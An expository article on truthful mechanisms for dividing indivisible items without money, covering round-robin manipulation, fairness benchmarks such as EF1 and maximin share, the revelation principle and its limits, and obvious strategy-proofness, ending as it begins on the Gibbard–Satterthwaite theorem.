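# The revelation principle, dictatorship theorems and truthful allocation without money

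## The problem of dividing items without money

Fair division is the study of how to share things among people who want them. Its oldest methods deal with things that can be cut, such as land or cake, but much of what people have to share cannot be divided. Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026) lists household effects after a divorce or a death, time slots at a pottery studio and athletes in a sports draft. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) adds course seats at a university and scarce servers that a company must assign to its teams.

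In the server case, a team with a slower but workable alternative claims to have none so that it can jump ahead of a team that really has none, and the manager cannot check. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory and economics, asks which procedures still work when participants answer in their own interest. Prices help a great deal. Without them, the results are much more restrictive, and the procedures that work without using chance are often close to letting one person choose. The two main ways out are lotteries and limits on the preferences participants may have.

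### The model

An organiser divides a set M of m indivisible items among n agents. An allocation gives each agent i a set of items Aᵢ, called a bundle, and no item goes to two agents. Some results require every item to go to somebody, while others let the organiser throw items away.

Agent i has a valuation vᵢ, which assigns a non-negative number to every bundle. In most of what follows, valuations are additive, meaning that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. An agent who values a at 10 and c at 2 values the two together at 12. Additive valuations cannot describe pairs of shoes, where the left one is worth little without the right, or near-duplicates, where a second copy adds less than the first. Additivity is a strong assumption, but it lets an agent describe her preferences over 2ᵐ bundles with m numbers, one for each item.

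Valuations are private. A mechanism is a rule f that turns the agents' messages into an allocation, and it is direct if each message is a report of the agent's preferences. (A result known as the revelation principle justifies looking mainly at direct mechanisms.) Write v₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except i, and fᵢ for the bundle that i receives. The mechanism is truthful, or strategy-proof, if

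vᵢ(fᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) ≥ vᵢ(fᵢ(wᵢ, v₋ᵢ))

for every agent i, every true valuation vᵢ, every lie wᵢ and every v₋ᵢ. Both sides use the true valuation vᵢ to measure what the agent gets; only the report changes. Because the inequality holds whatever the others report, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best for an agent regardless of what anyone else does. She does not have to guess.

### How a lie pays

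Round-robin is probably the most familiar way to share out items. The agents take turns in a fixed order, and at each turn the agent receives whichever remaining item she has reported as most valuable. Suppose agent 1 goes first and the true values are these:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

If both are honest, agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets b, agent 1 gets c and agent 2 gets d. Agent 1 ends up with 12 and agent 2 with 15. If agent 1 instead claims that b is her favourite and a her second choice, she gets b first. Agent 2 then takes c, because a is worth only 1 to her, leaving a for agent 1's next turn. Agent 1 ends up with 19 and agent 2 with 13.

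As Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024) point out in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, an agent has no reason to take a desirable item early if nobody else wants it. The lie is not a dominant strategy either. If agent 2 had the same values as agent 1 and agent 1 asked for b first, agent 2 would take a, and agent 1 would finish with b and c, worth 11 instead of 12. Her best report depends on what agent 2 reports, which she may not know.

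Finding a best reply in round-robin can also be laborious. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2021) note in *Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents* that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is likely to exist for large cases, although one exists for any fixed number of agents. This difficulty offers little protection against lying, because in their smallest example, with two agents and three items, an agent can benefit from a lie that anybody could find by hand.

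### What money does

A second-price auction sells one item. Each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the item and pays the second-highest bid. If an agent values the item at v and the highest rival bid is p, winning is worth v − p to her and losing is worth 0. If she bids v, she wins exactly when v − p is positive. Bidding higher could only add wins at a price above v, and bidding lower could only make her miss wins at a price below v. So honest bidding is a dominant strategy, and the item goes to whoever values it most.

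Take the payment away and this stops working. An agent who values the item at 1 and an agent who values it at 1,000 both simply want it, and nothing deters the first from reporting a million. Suppose two agents both attach a positive value to the item, and a deterministic truthful mechanism always hands it to one of them. Then it gives the item to the same agent whatever they report:

1. Suppose agent 1 gets the item when the reports are (x, y). Then she gets it at (x′, y) for every x′ > 0, since otherwise an agent 1 whose true value is x′ would gain by reporting x.
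2. So agent 2 gets nothing at (x′, y). She then gets nothing at (x′, y′) for every y′ > 0, since otherwise an agent 2 whose true value is y would gain by reporting y′.
3. Somebody always gets the item, so agent 1 gets it at every (x′, y′). If agent 2 gets it at (x, y), the same argument works with the names exchanged.

Only the third line uses the assumption that the item always goes to somebody. Without it, the first two lines still show that one of the two agents never gets the item, so allowing the mechanism to discard the item does not help her. The restriction to deterministic mechanisms matters more, because a coin toss is also truthful and treats the two agents alike. The mechanism in the proof is the smallest case of a serial dictatorship, in which agents choose in a fixed order.

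The law sometimes forbids charging for items. Nearly every country bans the sale of kidneys, and public schools do not auction their places. In other settings, bids depend on wealth as well as on how much the bidder wants the item, so an auction of course seats would favour richer students. Teams inside a company bid with the company's money, so the people who decide to pay a high price may not bear the cost themselves. Some business schools give students points to bid with, but these do not count as money here if they buy nothing else, because a student gives up nothing outside the auction by spending them all. The case against payments is weakest for heirs and divorcing couples, who can and often do pay one another, provided that somebody has the cash.

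### Efficiency, neutrality and non-bossiness

Always giving the item to agent 1 looks unfair, but it is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This holds even if agent 2 values the item a thousand times as much, because moving it to agent 2 would make agent 1 worse off.

With several items, truthful mechanisms can fail this test. Babaioff and Manaker Morag give an example with three items, in which the first agent picks one and the second gets the other two. The first agent does best by picking honestly. If the first agent values the items at 11, 10 and 10, and the second values them at 10, 1 and 1, the first takes the item worth 11 and the second gets a bundle worth 2. Both would be better off if they swapped bundles, since the first would have 20 and the second 10.

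Neutrality is another property that appears in many of the theorems. A mechanism is neutral if renaming the items in every agent's report renames them the same way in the outcome and changes nothing else. A mechanism that gives item a to agent 1 and item b to agent 2, whatever they report, is truthful but not neutral, because swapping the two names in both reports does not swap the items in the outcome.

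A mechanism is non-bossy if no agent can change what others get without changing what she gets herself. Suppose a mechanism for three agents and three items gives agent 1 her favourite item, agent 2 agent 1's second choice, and agent 3 the remaining item. Nobody gains by lying, and the names of the items play no role. But the mechanism is bossy, because agent 1 can swap the other two agents' items by reversing her second and third choices, while still getting her favourite.

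Neutrality is easy to defend, since the label on an item should not decide who receives it. Non-bossiness is more debatable. Babaioff and Manaker Morag rely on it heavily, but acknowledge that the economist William Thomson grants its technical appeal and has criticised it in various models. Non-bossiness holds automatically when there are two agents and every item is handed out, because one agent's bundle determines the other's.

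### What counts as fair

An allocation is proportional if each of the n agents gets at least 1/n of her value for all the items together. It is envy-free if no agent values another's bundle above her own. When every item is allocated, an envy-free allocation is also proportional, and for two agents the two conditions are equivalent. With three agents, an allocation can be proportional without being envy-free. For example, an agent who values three items at 5, 4 and 3 and receives the one she values at 4 has exactly a third of her total of 12, but she still envies the agent who receives the item she values at 5.

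When two agents want a single item, neither condition can be met, so researchers have weakened each of them. An allocation is EF1, or envy-free up to one item, if any agent's envy of another bundle disappears once some item is removed from that bundle. In the one-item case, removing the item ends the loser's envy. EFX, or envy-free up to any item, is stricter because the envy must disappear whichever item is removed. Suppose an agent values three items at 10, 1 and 1 and receives one of the small ones, while the other agent gets the rest. Removing the large item leaves the other bundle worth 1 to her, the same as her own, so the allocation is EF1 from her point of view. It is not EFX, because removing the small item instead leaves a bundle she values at 10.

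The weakenings of proportionality set a target value for each agent instead of comparing bundles. Her maximin share (MMS) is the most she could secure by splitting the items into n bundles and receiving the one she values least. The truncated proportional share (TPS) is her 1/n share after each item's value is capped at that share. Formally it is the largest t that satisfies

t = (1/n) · Σ min(vᵢ(g), t),

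where the sum runs over all items g. For two agents the three benchmarks look like this:

| Her values for the items | Proportional share | TPS | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

In the last row, a cap of 2 turns the values into 2, 1 and 1, and half their sum is again 2. The cap stops one large item from inflating what she can demand.

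The TPS is never below the MMS. If an agent's MMS is u, she can split the items into n bundles that are each worth at least u to her. Each bundle is still worth at least u after every item's value is capped at u, so the capped total is at least n·u and the TPS is at least u. A mechanism that guarantees some fraction of the TPS therefore guarantees the same fraction of the MMS. The TPS is also quick to compute, as Ma and colleagues note, whereas computing the MMS is NP-hard.

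### What is possible when the values are known

If the organiser knows everyone's valuation, round-robin always produces an EF1 allocation. *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. For any two agents i and j, the item i picks on her first turn is worth at least as much to her as the item j picks on his second, because j's item was still available when she chose. The same holds for her second pick and his third, and so on. Only j's first pick is left out of these comparisons, so removing it eliminates any envy i has towards j.

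Two agents can both get their full MMS if one splits the items as evenly as she can and the other chooses. With three or more agents, it is sometimes impossible to give everyone their full MMS. Ma and colleagues report that no procedure can guarantee three agents more than 39/40 of their MMS, and that the best fraction proved possible for every number of agents rose to 10/13 and then to 7/9. The TPS is a stricter standard, and the most one can guarantee each of n agents is n/(2n − 1) of it. The middle row of the table shows why two agents cannot both be guaranteed more than 2/3. If both have those values, one of them gets at most one item, which is worth 1, while the TPS is 1.5.

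Whether an EFX allocation always exists was an open question for years. In 2026, Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues constructed a case with three agents and eight items in which no allocation is EFX (*EFX Need Not Exist*). They first found one version with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a logical formula, and then found a symmetric version that a reader can check by hand. With three agents and at most seven items, an EFX allocation always exists.

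The valuations in their example are not additive, however, because items have overlapping features and a feature counts once no matter how many items in the bundle have it. With additive valuations, EFX allocations always exist for three agents, but whether they always exist for four or more is an open question. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 30 November 2026) includes a survey of results, which lists an existence proof for four additive agents with up to nine items but no additive counterexample.

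All of this assumes that agents report their true values. If they lie, round-robin is EF1 only with respect to the reported values. Even in a pure Nash equilibrium, where each agent's report is a best reply to the others, the outcome may not be EF1 by the true values. Amanatidis and colleagues announced a proof in 2021 that it always is, but in 2026 largely the same team found a gap in the proof and gave a counterexample.

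Their example has three agents and eight items. Agent 2 values three items at 8, three at 5 and two at 2, while the others value all eight equally. In the equilibrium she gets the three items she values at 5, worth 15 in total, and no other report would get her more. Agent 1 gets the three she values at 8, so his bundle is worth 16 to her even with one of them removed. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that in every such equilibrium, each agent values their own bundle at least half as much as any other agent's bundle with its best item removed. They also construct equilibria showing that no guarantee above two-thirds is possible.

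## How the revelation principle works and where it stops

Instead of handing out forms, an organiser could have people pick items in turn, bid with tokens or make offers over several rounds, and nobody could examine every such procedure. By the revelation principle, if a procedure leads to some outcome when every agent follows a dominant strategy, then a direct mechanism leads to the same outcome when every agent reports honestly, and honesty is a dominant strategy in that mechanism. So an organiser who wants agents to have dominant strategies only needs to consider truthful direct mechanisms.

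### Turning a procedure into a form

Suppose three heirs are to divide a clock, a painting and a rug, one item each. They enter the room one at a time, in a fixed order, and each takes an item. An heir's strategy is a plan for what to take from every set of items she might find. Taking the remaining item she likes most is a dominant strategy, because she cannot affect what earlier heirs took and does not care what later heirs take.

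The organiser can replace the visits with a form. Each heir ranks the three items, and the organiser goes through the forms in the same order as the visits, giving each heir her highest-ranked remaining item. If they rank the items truthfully, each heir gets what she would have taken in person. An heir who likes the painting best but ranks the clock first may be given the clock while the painting is still available. She had no reason to make that choice in person, so she has no reason to make it on the form.

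The general proof follows the same steps. Write g for the rule that turns everyone's plans into an allocation, and suppose that the plan σᵢ(vᵢ) is dominant for agent i when her valuation is vᵢ. The organiser collects valuations and carries out the plans on the agents' behalf:

f(v₁, …, vₙ) = g(σ₁(v₁), …, σₙ(vₙ)).

If agent i reports wᵢ instead of vᵢ, the only change is that the organiser carries out σᵢ(wᵢ) for her. That plan was open to her in the original procedure, where σᵢ(vᵢ) was at least as good whatever the others did. Therefore

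vᵢ(fᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) = vᵢ(gᵢ(σᵢ(vᵢ), σ₋ᵢ(v₋ᵢ))) ≥ vᵢ(gᵢ(σᵢ(wᵢ), σ₋ᵢ(v₋ᵢ))) = vᵢ(fᵢ(wᵢ, v₋ᵢ)),

which is the definition of truthfulness.

The organiser has to carry out the plan that the agent would have followed herself. Round-robin with submitted values does not do this, because it picks each agent's favourite first, which a shrewd agent often would not do. An agent can therefore still gain by lying on the form.

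### The version for Bayesian equilibrium

Many procedures have no dominant strategies, but agents may still have a best plan given what they expect of one another. Economists model these expectations with a prior, a probability distribution over everyone's valuations. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each agent's plan maximises her expected value under the prior, given her own valuation and the plans of the others. The revelation principle also holds for Bayesian equilibria. For any Bayesian equilibrium of any procedure, there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium with the same outcome. The proof is the one above with expected values on both sides of the inequality.

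*Equilibria of Round-Robin* (Goldberg, Hollender and Tyrovolas, 2026) gives a small example of the difference. Agent 1 picks an item, agent 2 picks one, and agent 1 gets the last.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If agent 1 starts with her favourite, x, agent 2 takes y and she finishes with 4. If she starts with y, agent 2 takes z and she finishes with 5.

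Suppose that agent 2 has these values only with probability q, and otherwise has the same values as agent 1. If his values are the same as hers, he would take x after she takes y, leaving her with 3, whereas starting with x would still give her 4. Starting with y is therefore worth 5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 2q to her on average, which is more than 4 when q is above one half.

At q = 3/4, the organiser takes y first for an agent who reports values of 3, 2 and 1 on the form. She expects 4.5, and no false report can raise that. But honesty is not a dominant strategy, because if agent 2 turns out to share her values, she gets 3, and a lie that made the organiser start with x would have given her 4. At q = 1/4 the organiser would have to start with x, so the direct mechanism depends on the prior even though the picking procedure does not.

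Allan Gibbard published the dominant-strategy version in 1973, in the same paper as his theorem on dictatorship in voting. In 1979, Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin extended the principle to Bayesian equilibrium, as did Roger Myerson in a separate paper.

### Menus

Truthfulness has an equivalent form that is often easier to work with. Fix the reports of everyone except agent i, and list every bundle that she could get by varying her own report. This list is her menu:

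Menuᵢ(v₋ᵢ) = { fᵢ(wᵢ, v₋ᵢ) : wᵢ is any valuation }.

A mechanism is truthful exactly when an honest agent always receives a best bundle from her menu, the set of bundles she could get by varying her report. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, credit this result to Hammond (1979) and give a short proof. If the mechanism is truthful, no report gets her a better bundle than honesty does, so the bundle she gets by being honest is a best one on the menu. Conversely, her report cannot change the menu, so if honesty always gets her a best bundle on it, no lie can do better.

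In the heirs' procedure, an heir's menu is the set of items left when her turn comes. In a second-price auction, a bidder's menu is to get nothing or to buy the item at the highest rival bid. The round-robin example with four items fails the menu test. When agent 2 reports honestly, agent 1's menu contains every pair of items except the pair b and c. Her best pair is a and b, worth 19, but if she reports honestly she gets a and c, worth 12.

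When a single item is allocated without payments among agents who all want it, each menu has only one entry, because anyone offered the item would take it. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) uses menus to measure an agent's influence over her own outcome. In a yes-or-no vote, for example, a voter has both outcomes on her menu if her vote is decisive and only one otherwise.

Designing a truthful mechanism thus means giving each agent a menu that depends only on the other agents' reports, while ensuring that no two agents ever choose the same item. The second requirement is harder to meet because agents choose from their menus at the same time. The easiest way to meet it is to have them choose in a fixed order.

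### What an impossibility theorem rules out

The principle also extends negative results beyond truthful mechanisms. If no truthful mechanism can always produce allocations with some property, then no procedure can do so in dominant strategies, because the organiser could turn any such procedure into a form that was a truthful mechanism with that property. For instance, Amanatidis and colleagues report that no deterministic truthful mechanism for two agents can always produce EF1 allocations of more than four items. Adding tokens, sealed offers or extra rounds therefore cannot guarantee EF1 in this case if the organiser insists on dominant strategies and uses neither chance nor payments.

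Several assumptions support this reasoning, and relaxing any of them can give procedures other than truthful direct mechanisms an advantage.

### Other equilibria

The principle guarantees that a direct mechanism has at least one equilibrium with the desired outcome, but the mechanism may have others. For example, if one bidder in a second-price auction values the item at 10 and bids 0, while another values it at 4 and bids 100, neither can gain by changing only their own bid. The second wins and pays nothing, while the first would have to pay 100 to win. So a truthful auction also has an equilibrium that gives the item to the bidder who values it less. The heirs' form avoids this problem if nobody is indifferent between two items. The first heir gets her favourite in every equilibrium because she can always secure it, then the second gets his favourite of what is left, and so on.

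Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, worked out when these extra equilibria matter to the designer. In his main example, two agents each have a private type, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each reports a type, and the pair of reports is the outcome. With illustrative numbers, the payoffs are:

| | Both honest | Both lie | Exactly one lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 0 | 0 | −1 |
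| Designer | 10 | 4 | 1 |

Each agent wants to do whatever the other does, so it is an equilibrium for both to be honest and also for both to lie. In other equilibria, each is honest half the time on average, and the designer's expected payoff is 10/4 + 4/4 + 1/2 = 4. The mechanism therefore gives the designer an expected payoff of either 10 or 4, depending on the equilibrium.

Whitmeyer then lets each agent send a third message. He sets the payoffs so that this message is always better than lying and, once nobody lies, honesty is better than the third message. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, and the designer gets 10 for certain. A direct mechanism cannot copy this, because each agent has two types and so only two possible reports. The designer needs all four combinations of reports to earn 10 for all four combinations of types, so none are left for the outcomes that made lying unattractive.

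Whitmeyer's theorem covers designers who judge a mechanism by the whole set of payoffs it could give them in equilibrium. It assumes that this judgement lies between the worst and the best payoff and changes continuously with the set. Such a designer can consider only truthful direct mechanisms without loss in every environment if and only if they judge each mechanism by its best equilibrium. It was already known that the principle works for these optimistic designers, and Whitmeyer showed that it can fail for every other designer the theorem covers. A cautious designer may still lose nothing in a particular environment, as the heirs' form shows.

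Whitmeyer proves that, with private values and independent types, a designer who can charge freely can make honesty the only equilibrium at an arbitrarily small cost. The designer does this by adjusting payments so that they average zero when everyone is honest and eliminate the other equilibria. An organiser allocating school places cannot use payments this way.

### A designer who does not know the prior

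In the example with x, y and z, the organiser needed to know q to fill in agent 1's first move. If the agents know the prior and the organiser does not, the open procedure can outperform any form, because the agents use the prior when they choose.

*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) describes eBay as a designer in this position. The company applies one set of rules to all kinds of goods, lets each seller choose between an auction and a posted price, and takes a percentage of the sale. It does not need to know what buyers will pay for a particular vase, because the seller has some idea.

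To measure what a designer loses by using forms, Hartline compares worst cases. For each prior, take the mechanism's performance as a fraction of the best that a designer who knew the prior could achieve, and then take the smallest such fraction over all priors. Let ρ(all) be the highest guarantee that any mechanism can offer, and ρ(direct) the highest with mechanisms in which agents report only their own valuations and honesty is an equilibrium under every prior. The revelation gap, which Yiding Feng and Hartline introduced in 2018, is

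1 − ρ(direct) / ρ(all).

A gap of 0 means that forms cost nothing, and a gap of 1 means that only other procedures offer any guarantee. Hartline surveys three cases:

| Setting | Best guarantee with truthful forms | Best guarantee with any mechanism | Revelation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between one buyer and one seller | 0 | at least 0.5 | 1 |
| One item, bidders with equal and known budgets | 0.37 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 to 0.63 |
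| One buyer, price based on a single sample of values | 0.644 to 0.648 | 0.772 to 0.931 | 0.16 to 0.31 |

The first row has a short proof. Suppose a truthful form always gave a buyer and a seller at least some probability r > 0 of trading when the buyer's value v exceeded the seller's cost c. The buyer could report a value just above c and still trade with probability at least r, at an average price no higher than her report. Telling the truth must therefore give her an expected gain of at least r(v − c). By the same argument, the seller must also expect at least r(v − c). At the pair of values where the probability of trade is lowest, the total expected gain from trade is only r(v − c), so the organiser would have to subsidise the rest. Without a subsidy, truthful forms guarantee nothing, whereas a coin toss that picks one side to name a take-it-or-leave-it price guarantees half of what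 a fully informed designer could achieve.

These cases all involve money, so the figures do not carry over to dividing items without it, but one step in Hartline's argument does. If honesty must be an equilibrium under every prior, it must also be one under priors that make the others' valuations certain. An agent then has no uncertainty to average over, so the Bayesian condition becomes the dominant-strategy condition. An organiser who knows nothing about the prior and insists on forms can therefore use only mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy, and all the impossibility theorems for those mechanisms apply.

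The organiser could instead ask the agents for the prior and compare their answers. This works so well in theory that Hartline treats it as a flaw in the model, since nobody runs markets that way. Whitmeyer shows that the revelation principle holds again if agents can report the prior along with their types, although the organiser must still assume that they will play a favourable equilibrium.

### Agents who know each other's values

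Siblings dividing a house's contents may know one another's tastes quite well. The natural prediction is then a Nash equilibrium, in which each sibling's plan is a best reply to the others' actual plans. The dominant-strategy version of the revelation principle does not cover this case.

The proof breaks down because each agent's plan now depends on everybody's valuations. In the four-item round-robin, agent 1 picked b first because she knew that agent 2 did not want a. An organiser choosing for her would have to rely on agent 2's report, which he could exploit. If he reports honestly, the organiser picks b first for agent 1, and agent 2 gets c and d, worth 13 to him. If he copies agent 1's values, the organiser must pick a first for her, since agent 2 now seems likely to take it, and he gets b and d, worth 15. He could not do this in the open procedure, because agent 1 knew his real values.

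In that example, it is a Nash equilibrium for agent 1 to lie and agent 2 to report truthfully. Agent 1 gets the two items she values most, and once b is gone, agent 2 cannot do better than c and d. Neither agent envies the other under their true values, since agent 1 has her two favorite items and agent 2 values c and d at 13 and agent 1's bundle at 11.

This was not luck. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that with two agents, every pure Nash equilibrium of round-robin is EF1 by the true values. Let h be an agent's value for the best item she fails to get in equilibrium, and consider what she could have reported instead:

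1. She could have ranked first all the items in her bundle that she values above h, in the order she received them, and ranked everything else by its true value. Asking earlier for items she would get anyway cannot lose them, so she would still receive all of these.
2. From then on she would take the best item left at every turn. As in the proof that honest round-robin is EF1, each of her picks would be worth at least as much to her as the other agent's next pick. That leaves only his first pick, worth at most h to her.
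3. So her total value for all the items is at most twice the value of this new bundle, plus h. Her equilibrium bundle is at least as good as the new one, so the total is also at most twice its value, plus h.
4. The total is the sum of her value for her own bundle and her value for his. Subtracting shows that her bundle is worth at least as much as his minus h. Removing his best item therefore ends her envy.

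Two agents can thus reach an outcome in Nash equilibrium that no deterministic truthful mechanism can always give them. With three or more agents, equilibria can violate EF1, as the counterexample with eight items showed. Amanatidis and colleagues still prove that every equilibrium is proportional up to one item, so each agent would reach her 1/n share by adding one item from outside her bundle.

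At least one equilibrium is always EF1. In this equilibrium, every agent submits the same ranking, which is the order in which agents would pick the items if everyone were honest. In the four-item example, both agents rank a, b, c, d and receive what they would have received by being honest. Agent 1 no longer gains by starting with b, because agent 2 would take a. With the same values, the two agents can therefore end up with 19 and 13 or with 12 and 15, depending on which equilibrium they reach.

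Goldberg and colleagues study round-robin played openly, as in American sports drafts, where each team sees the earlier picks. Open play removes equilibria that depend on empty threats. In the example with x, y and z, agent 1 might pick x first for fear that agent 2 would otherwise take it, but agent 2 prefers z when his turn comes. In the remaining equilibria, called subgame-perfect, each agent's plan is a best reply to the others' plans from every point in the game onwards.

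With two additive agents, these equilibria are also EF1. With three, Goldberg and colleagues construct a case whose only equilibrium is not EF1. They contrast this with submitted lists, relying on the 2021 theorem that has since been refuted. A weaker contrast remains, since lists always allow at least one EF1 equilibrium while open play sometimes allows none.

It is also doubtful that real participants would find these equilibria. Two additive agents can compute one quickly. But Goldberg and colleagues prove that the problem becomes PSPACE-hard, and so almost certainly intractable for large cases, when even one of the two agents has diminishing returns from extra items, as a sports team does when a second goalkeeper adds less than the first. Fairness in Nash equilibrium therefore requires much more of the agents than truthfulness does, because they must know each other's values, work out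 the consequences and settle on the same equilibrium.

### Commitment and the freedom to lie

The revelation principle assumes that the organiser can commit to following the announced rule. In the heirs' procedure, the organiser never learns how much anyone likes the painting. A form can reveal this, and the organiser may be tempted to use the information. Suppose agent 1 has the first choice between two items, which she values at 10 and 9, and agent 2 values them at 10 and 1. An organiser who sees these numbers could give agent 1 her second choice, reasoning that she will hardly mind and that the total value will rise from 11 to 19. If she expects this, she will claim that the second item is worthless to her.

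In a 2001 paper, Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz studied what happens when the designer cannot fully commit. They found that with a single agent, the designer can still restrict attention to mechanisms with one message for each type, and honesty can still be a best strategy. However, the agent may have to be honest only some of the time. If she always told the truth, the designer would use the information in ways that made her unwilling to reveal it.

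The principle also assumes that an agent can imitate any other type. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont dropped this assumption in 1986, in work on partially verifiable information. Suppose every team wants a server, but a manager wants to give servers only to teams with medium or high workloads. A team can exaggerate its workload by one level without being caught, but a team with a low workload would be caught if it reported a high one.

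The manager wants to give servers to medium and high teams but not to low ones. If teams that report medium or high get servers, low teams will report medium and get them too. If only teams that report high get servers, medium teams will report high, which low teams cannot do. The second rule gives servers to the right teams, but only because medium teams lie. No truthful form can do the same, since it would have to give servers to teams that honestly report medium, and low teams could then report medium as well.

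Green and Laffont identified the condition that prevents such cases. If one type can pass as a second, and the second can pass as a third, then the first must be able to pass as the third. The usual argument then works, because any lie the organiser could tell on an agent's behalf is one she could have told herself. Organisers who check documents or audit claims may break this condition without noticing, and then a rule designed for exaggerated reports can work better than one designed for truthful reports.

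### Dominant strategies that people miss

The heirs' procedure and its form are equivalent in theory, but people find the procedure much easier. An heir in the room sees what is left and takes what she likes, while an heir filling in the form has to realise that ranking the painting first won't leave her worse off if somebody else gets it.

Li (2017) defined this difference precisely in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A strategy is obviously dominant if, for any deviation, at the first point where the two differ, the best result that could follow the deviation is no better than the worst result that could follow the strategy. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

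Open picking is obviously strategy-proof because an heir who takes her favourite remaining item is sure to get it, and no other choice can lead to anything better. The form is not obviously strategy-proof, because an heir who reports honestly might end up with her third choice, while one who swaps her first two choices might end up with her second. To see that the swap is a mistake, she must compare the two reports for every possible set of remaining items. Turning a procedure into a form can therefore destroy obvious strategy-proofness, so the revelation principle does not extend to it.

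Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University in 2015, in 36 fixed groups of four. In one part of the experiment, each group divided four money prizes, worth between nothing and $1.25, in ten rounds. Everybody could see the prizes, and a random score determined the order. Half the groups submitted rankings, and the other half took turns choosing from the prizes that were left. The correct ranking was simply the order of the amounts. In 2017 Li repeated the comparison with 404 new participants, who played once for prizes up to $15. These are the shares of games that did not end as they would have if everyone had followed the dominant strategy:

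| | Submitted rankings | Open choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Rounds 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| Single game, higher stakes | 40% | 8% |

In the ten-round version, 29% of the submitted rankings contained an error. The most common error was ranking the second-highest prize first, as if to avoid competing for the top prize. In the single game, participants who submitted a wrong ranking lost $2.30 on average. The participants knew what they wanted, so the errors must come from the mechanism.

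Li found the same pattern in auctions. A second-price auction with sealed bids is truthful, but only an ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, is obviously strategy-proof. In the first five rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by $8.04 on average with sealed bids and $3.19 with a rising price. In the last five rounds, the averages were $4.99 and $1.77. For comparison, a winner's expected profit was about $4 if everyone played correctly. The gap persisted in unfamiliar versions of both auctions, so the students' everyday experience with rising prices probably doesn't explain it.

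Li called the evidence preliminary. In a later experiment on rationing a divisible good, an obviously strategy-proof mechanism did not improve on the ordinary form.

People also make mistakes when much more than a few dollars is at stake. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017) reviews evidence from several countries on deferred acceptance, an algorithm that matches applicants to schools or hospitals. Applicants propose to institutions in order of preference, and each institution provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest. Honesty is a dominant strategy for applicants, but a substantial percentage misreport their preferences. Misreporting is more common among applicants with lower cognitive ability and those who expect stronger competition.

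Gonczarowski and colleagues propose keeping the algorithm but describing it through menus. When each institution has one place, the description for a given applicant has two steps. The first step runs the algorithm without her, with the institutions making the proposals. Her menu consists of every institution that ranks her above the applicant it was matched with in that run. The second step gives her the institution on the menu that she ranked highest. She gets the same match as under the original description, but she can see at once that her ranking does not affect the menu and that ranking honestly gets her the best place on it. In a companion experiment, they found that many participants could learn this description.

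Many truthful mechanisms have no obviously strategy-proof version, so changing the procedure itself is often impossible. Li proves this for top trading cycles, an algorithm for exchanging items among people who each own one. Each person points to the owner of the item she wants most, and whenever the pointing forms a circle, the people in it trade and leave.

Suppose three owners each like their own item least, and one of them must be the first to reveal which of the other two items she prefers. If she is honest, the other two may want each other's items and trade, leaving her with her own. If she names her second choice instead, its owner may want her item, and the two would trade. The best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty, so honesty is not obviously dominant for whoever goes first.

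Requiring obvious strategy-proofness can eliminate every rule except dictatorship. In *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, Panda and Pramanik (2026) consider a group that must agree in advance on what to do in each possible state of the world, when its members disagree about which outcomes are better and how likely each state is. Many truthful rules respect unanimous wishes in this setting, including some that let different people decide in different states. They prove that, among these rules, only those in which one person decides everything are also obviously strategy-proof.

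Obvious strategy-proofness also bears on commitment. Li considers an organiser who communicates with each agent privately and can make only promises whose violation that agent could detect herself. Such an organiser can carry out exactly the obviously strategy-proof rules. An heir who takes the painting from the room does not have to trust anyone to process a form correctly.

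## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and why allocation needs its own version

The best-known impossibility theorem about truthful mechanisms comes from voting, where a group must choose one outcome for everyone, such as a chairperson or the site of a new school. Each voter ranks the outcomes from best to worst without ties, and a voting rule picks a winner from the rankings. A rule is dictatorial if the same voter's favourite always wins.

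The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the theorem independently, in 1973 and 1975. Suppose there are at least three outcomes, each wins for some combination of rankings, and voters may rank the outcomes in any order. Then every truthful deterministic voting rule is dictatorial.

### How voters manipulate ordinary rules

Under plurality voting, the outcome with the most first places wins. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Biprofile Deviation Logic*, use an example with three voters, in which ties go to the outcome that comes first in the alphabet:

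| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | b | a | c |
| Voter 2 | a | b | c |
| Voter 3 | c | b | a |

If all three voters are honest, each outcome gets one first-place vote, and outcome a, voter 3's last choice, wins the tie. If voter 3 ranks b first instead, b wins by two votes to one.

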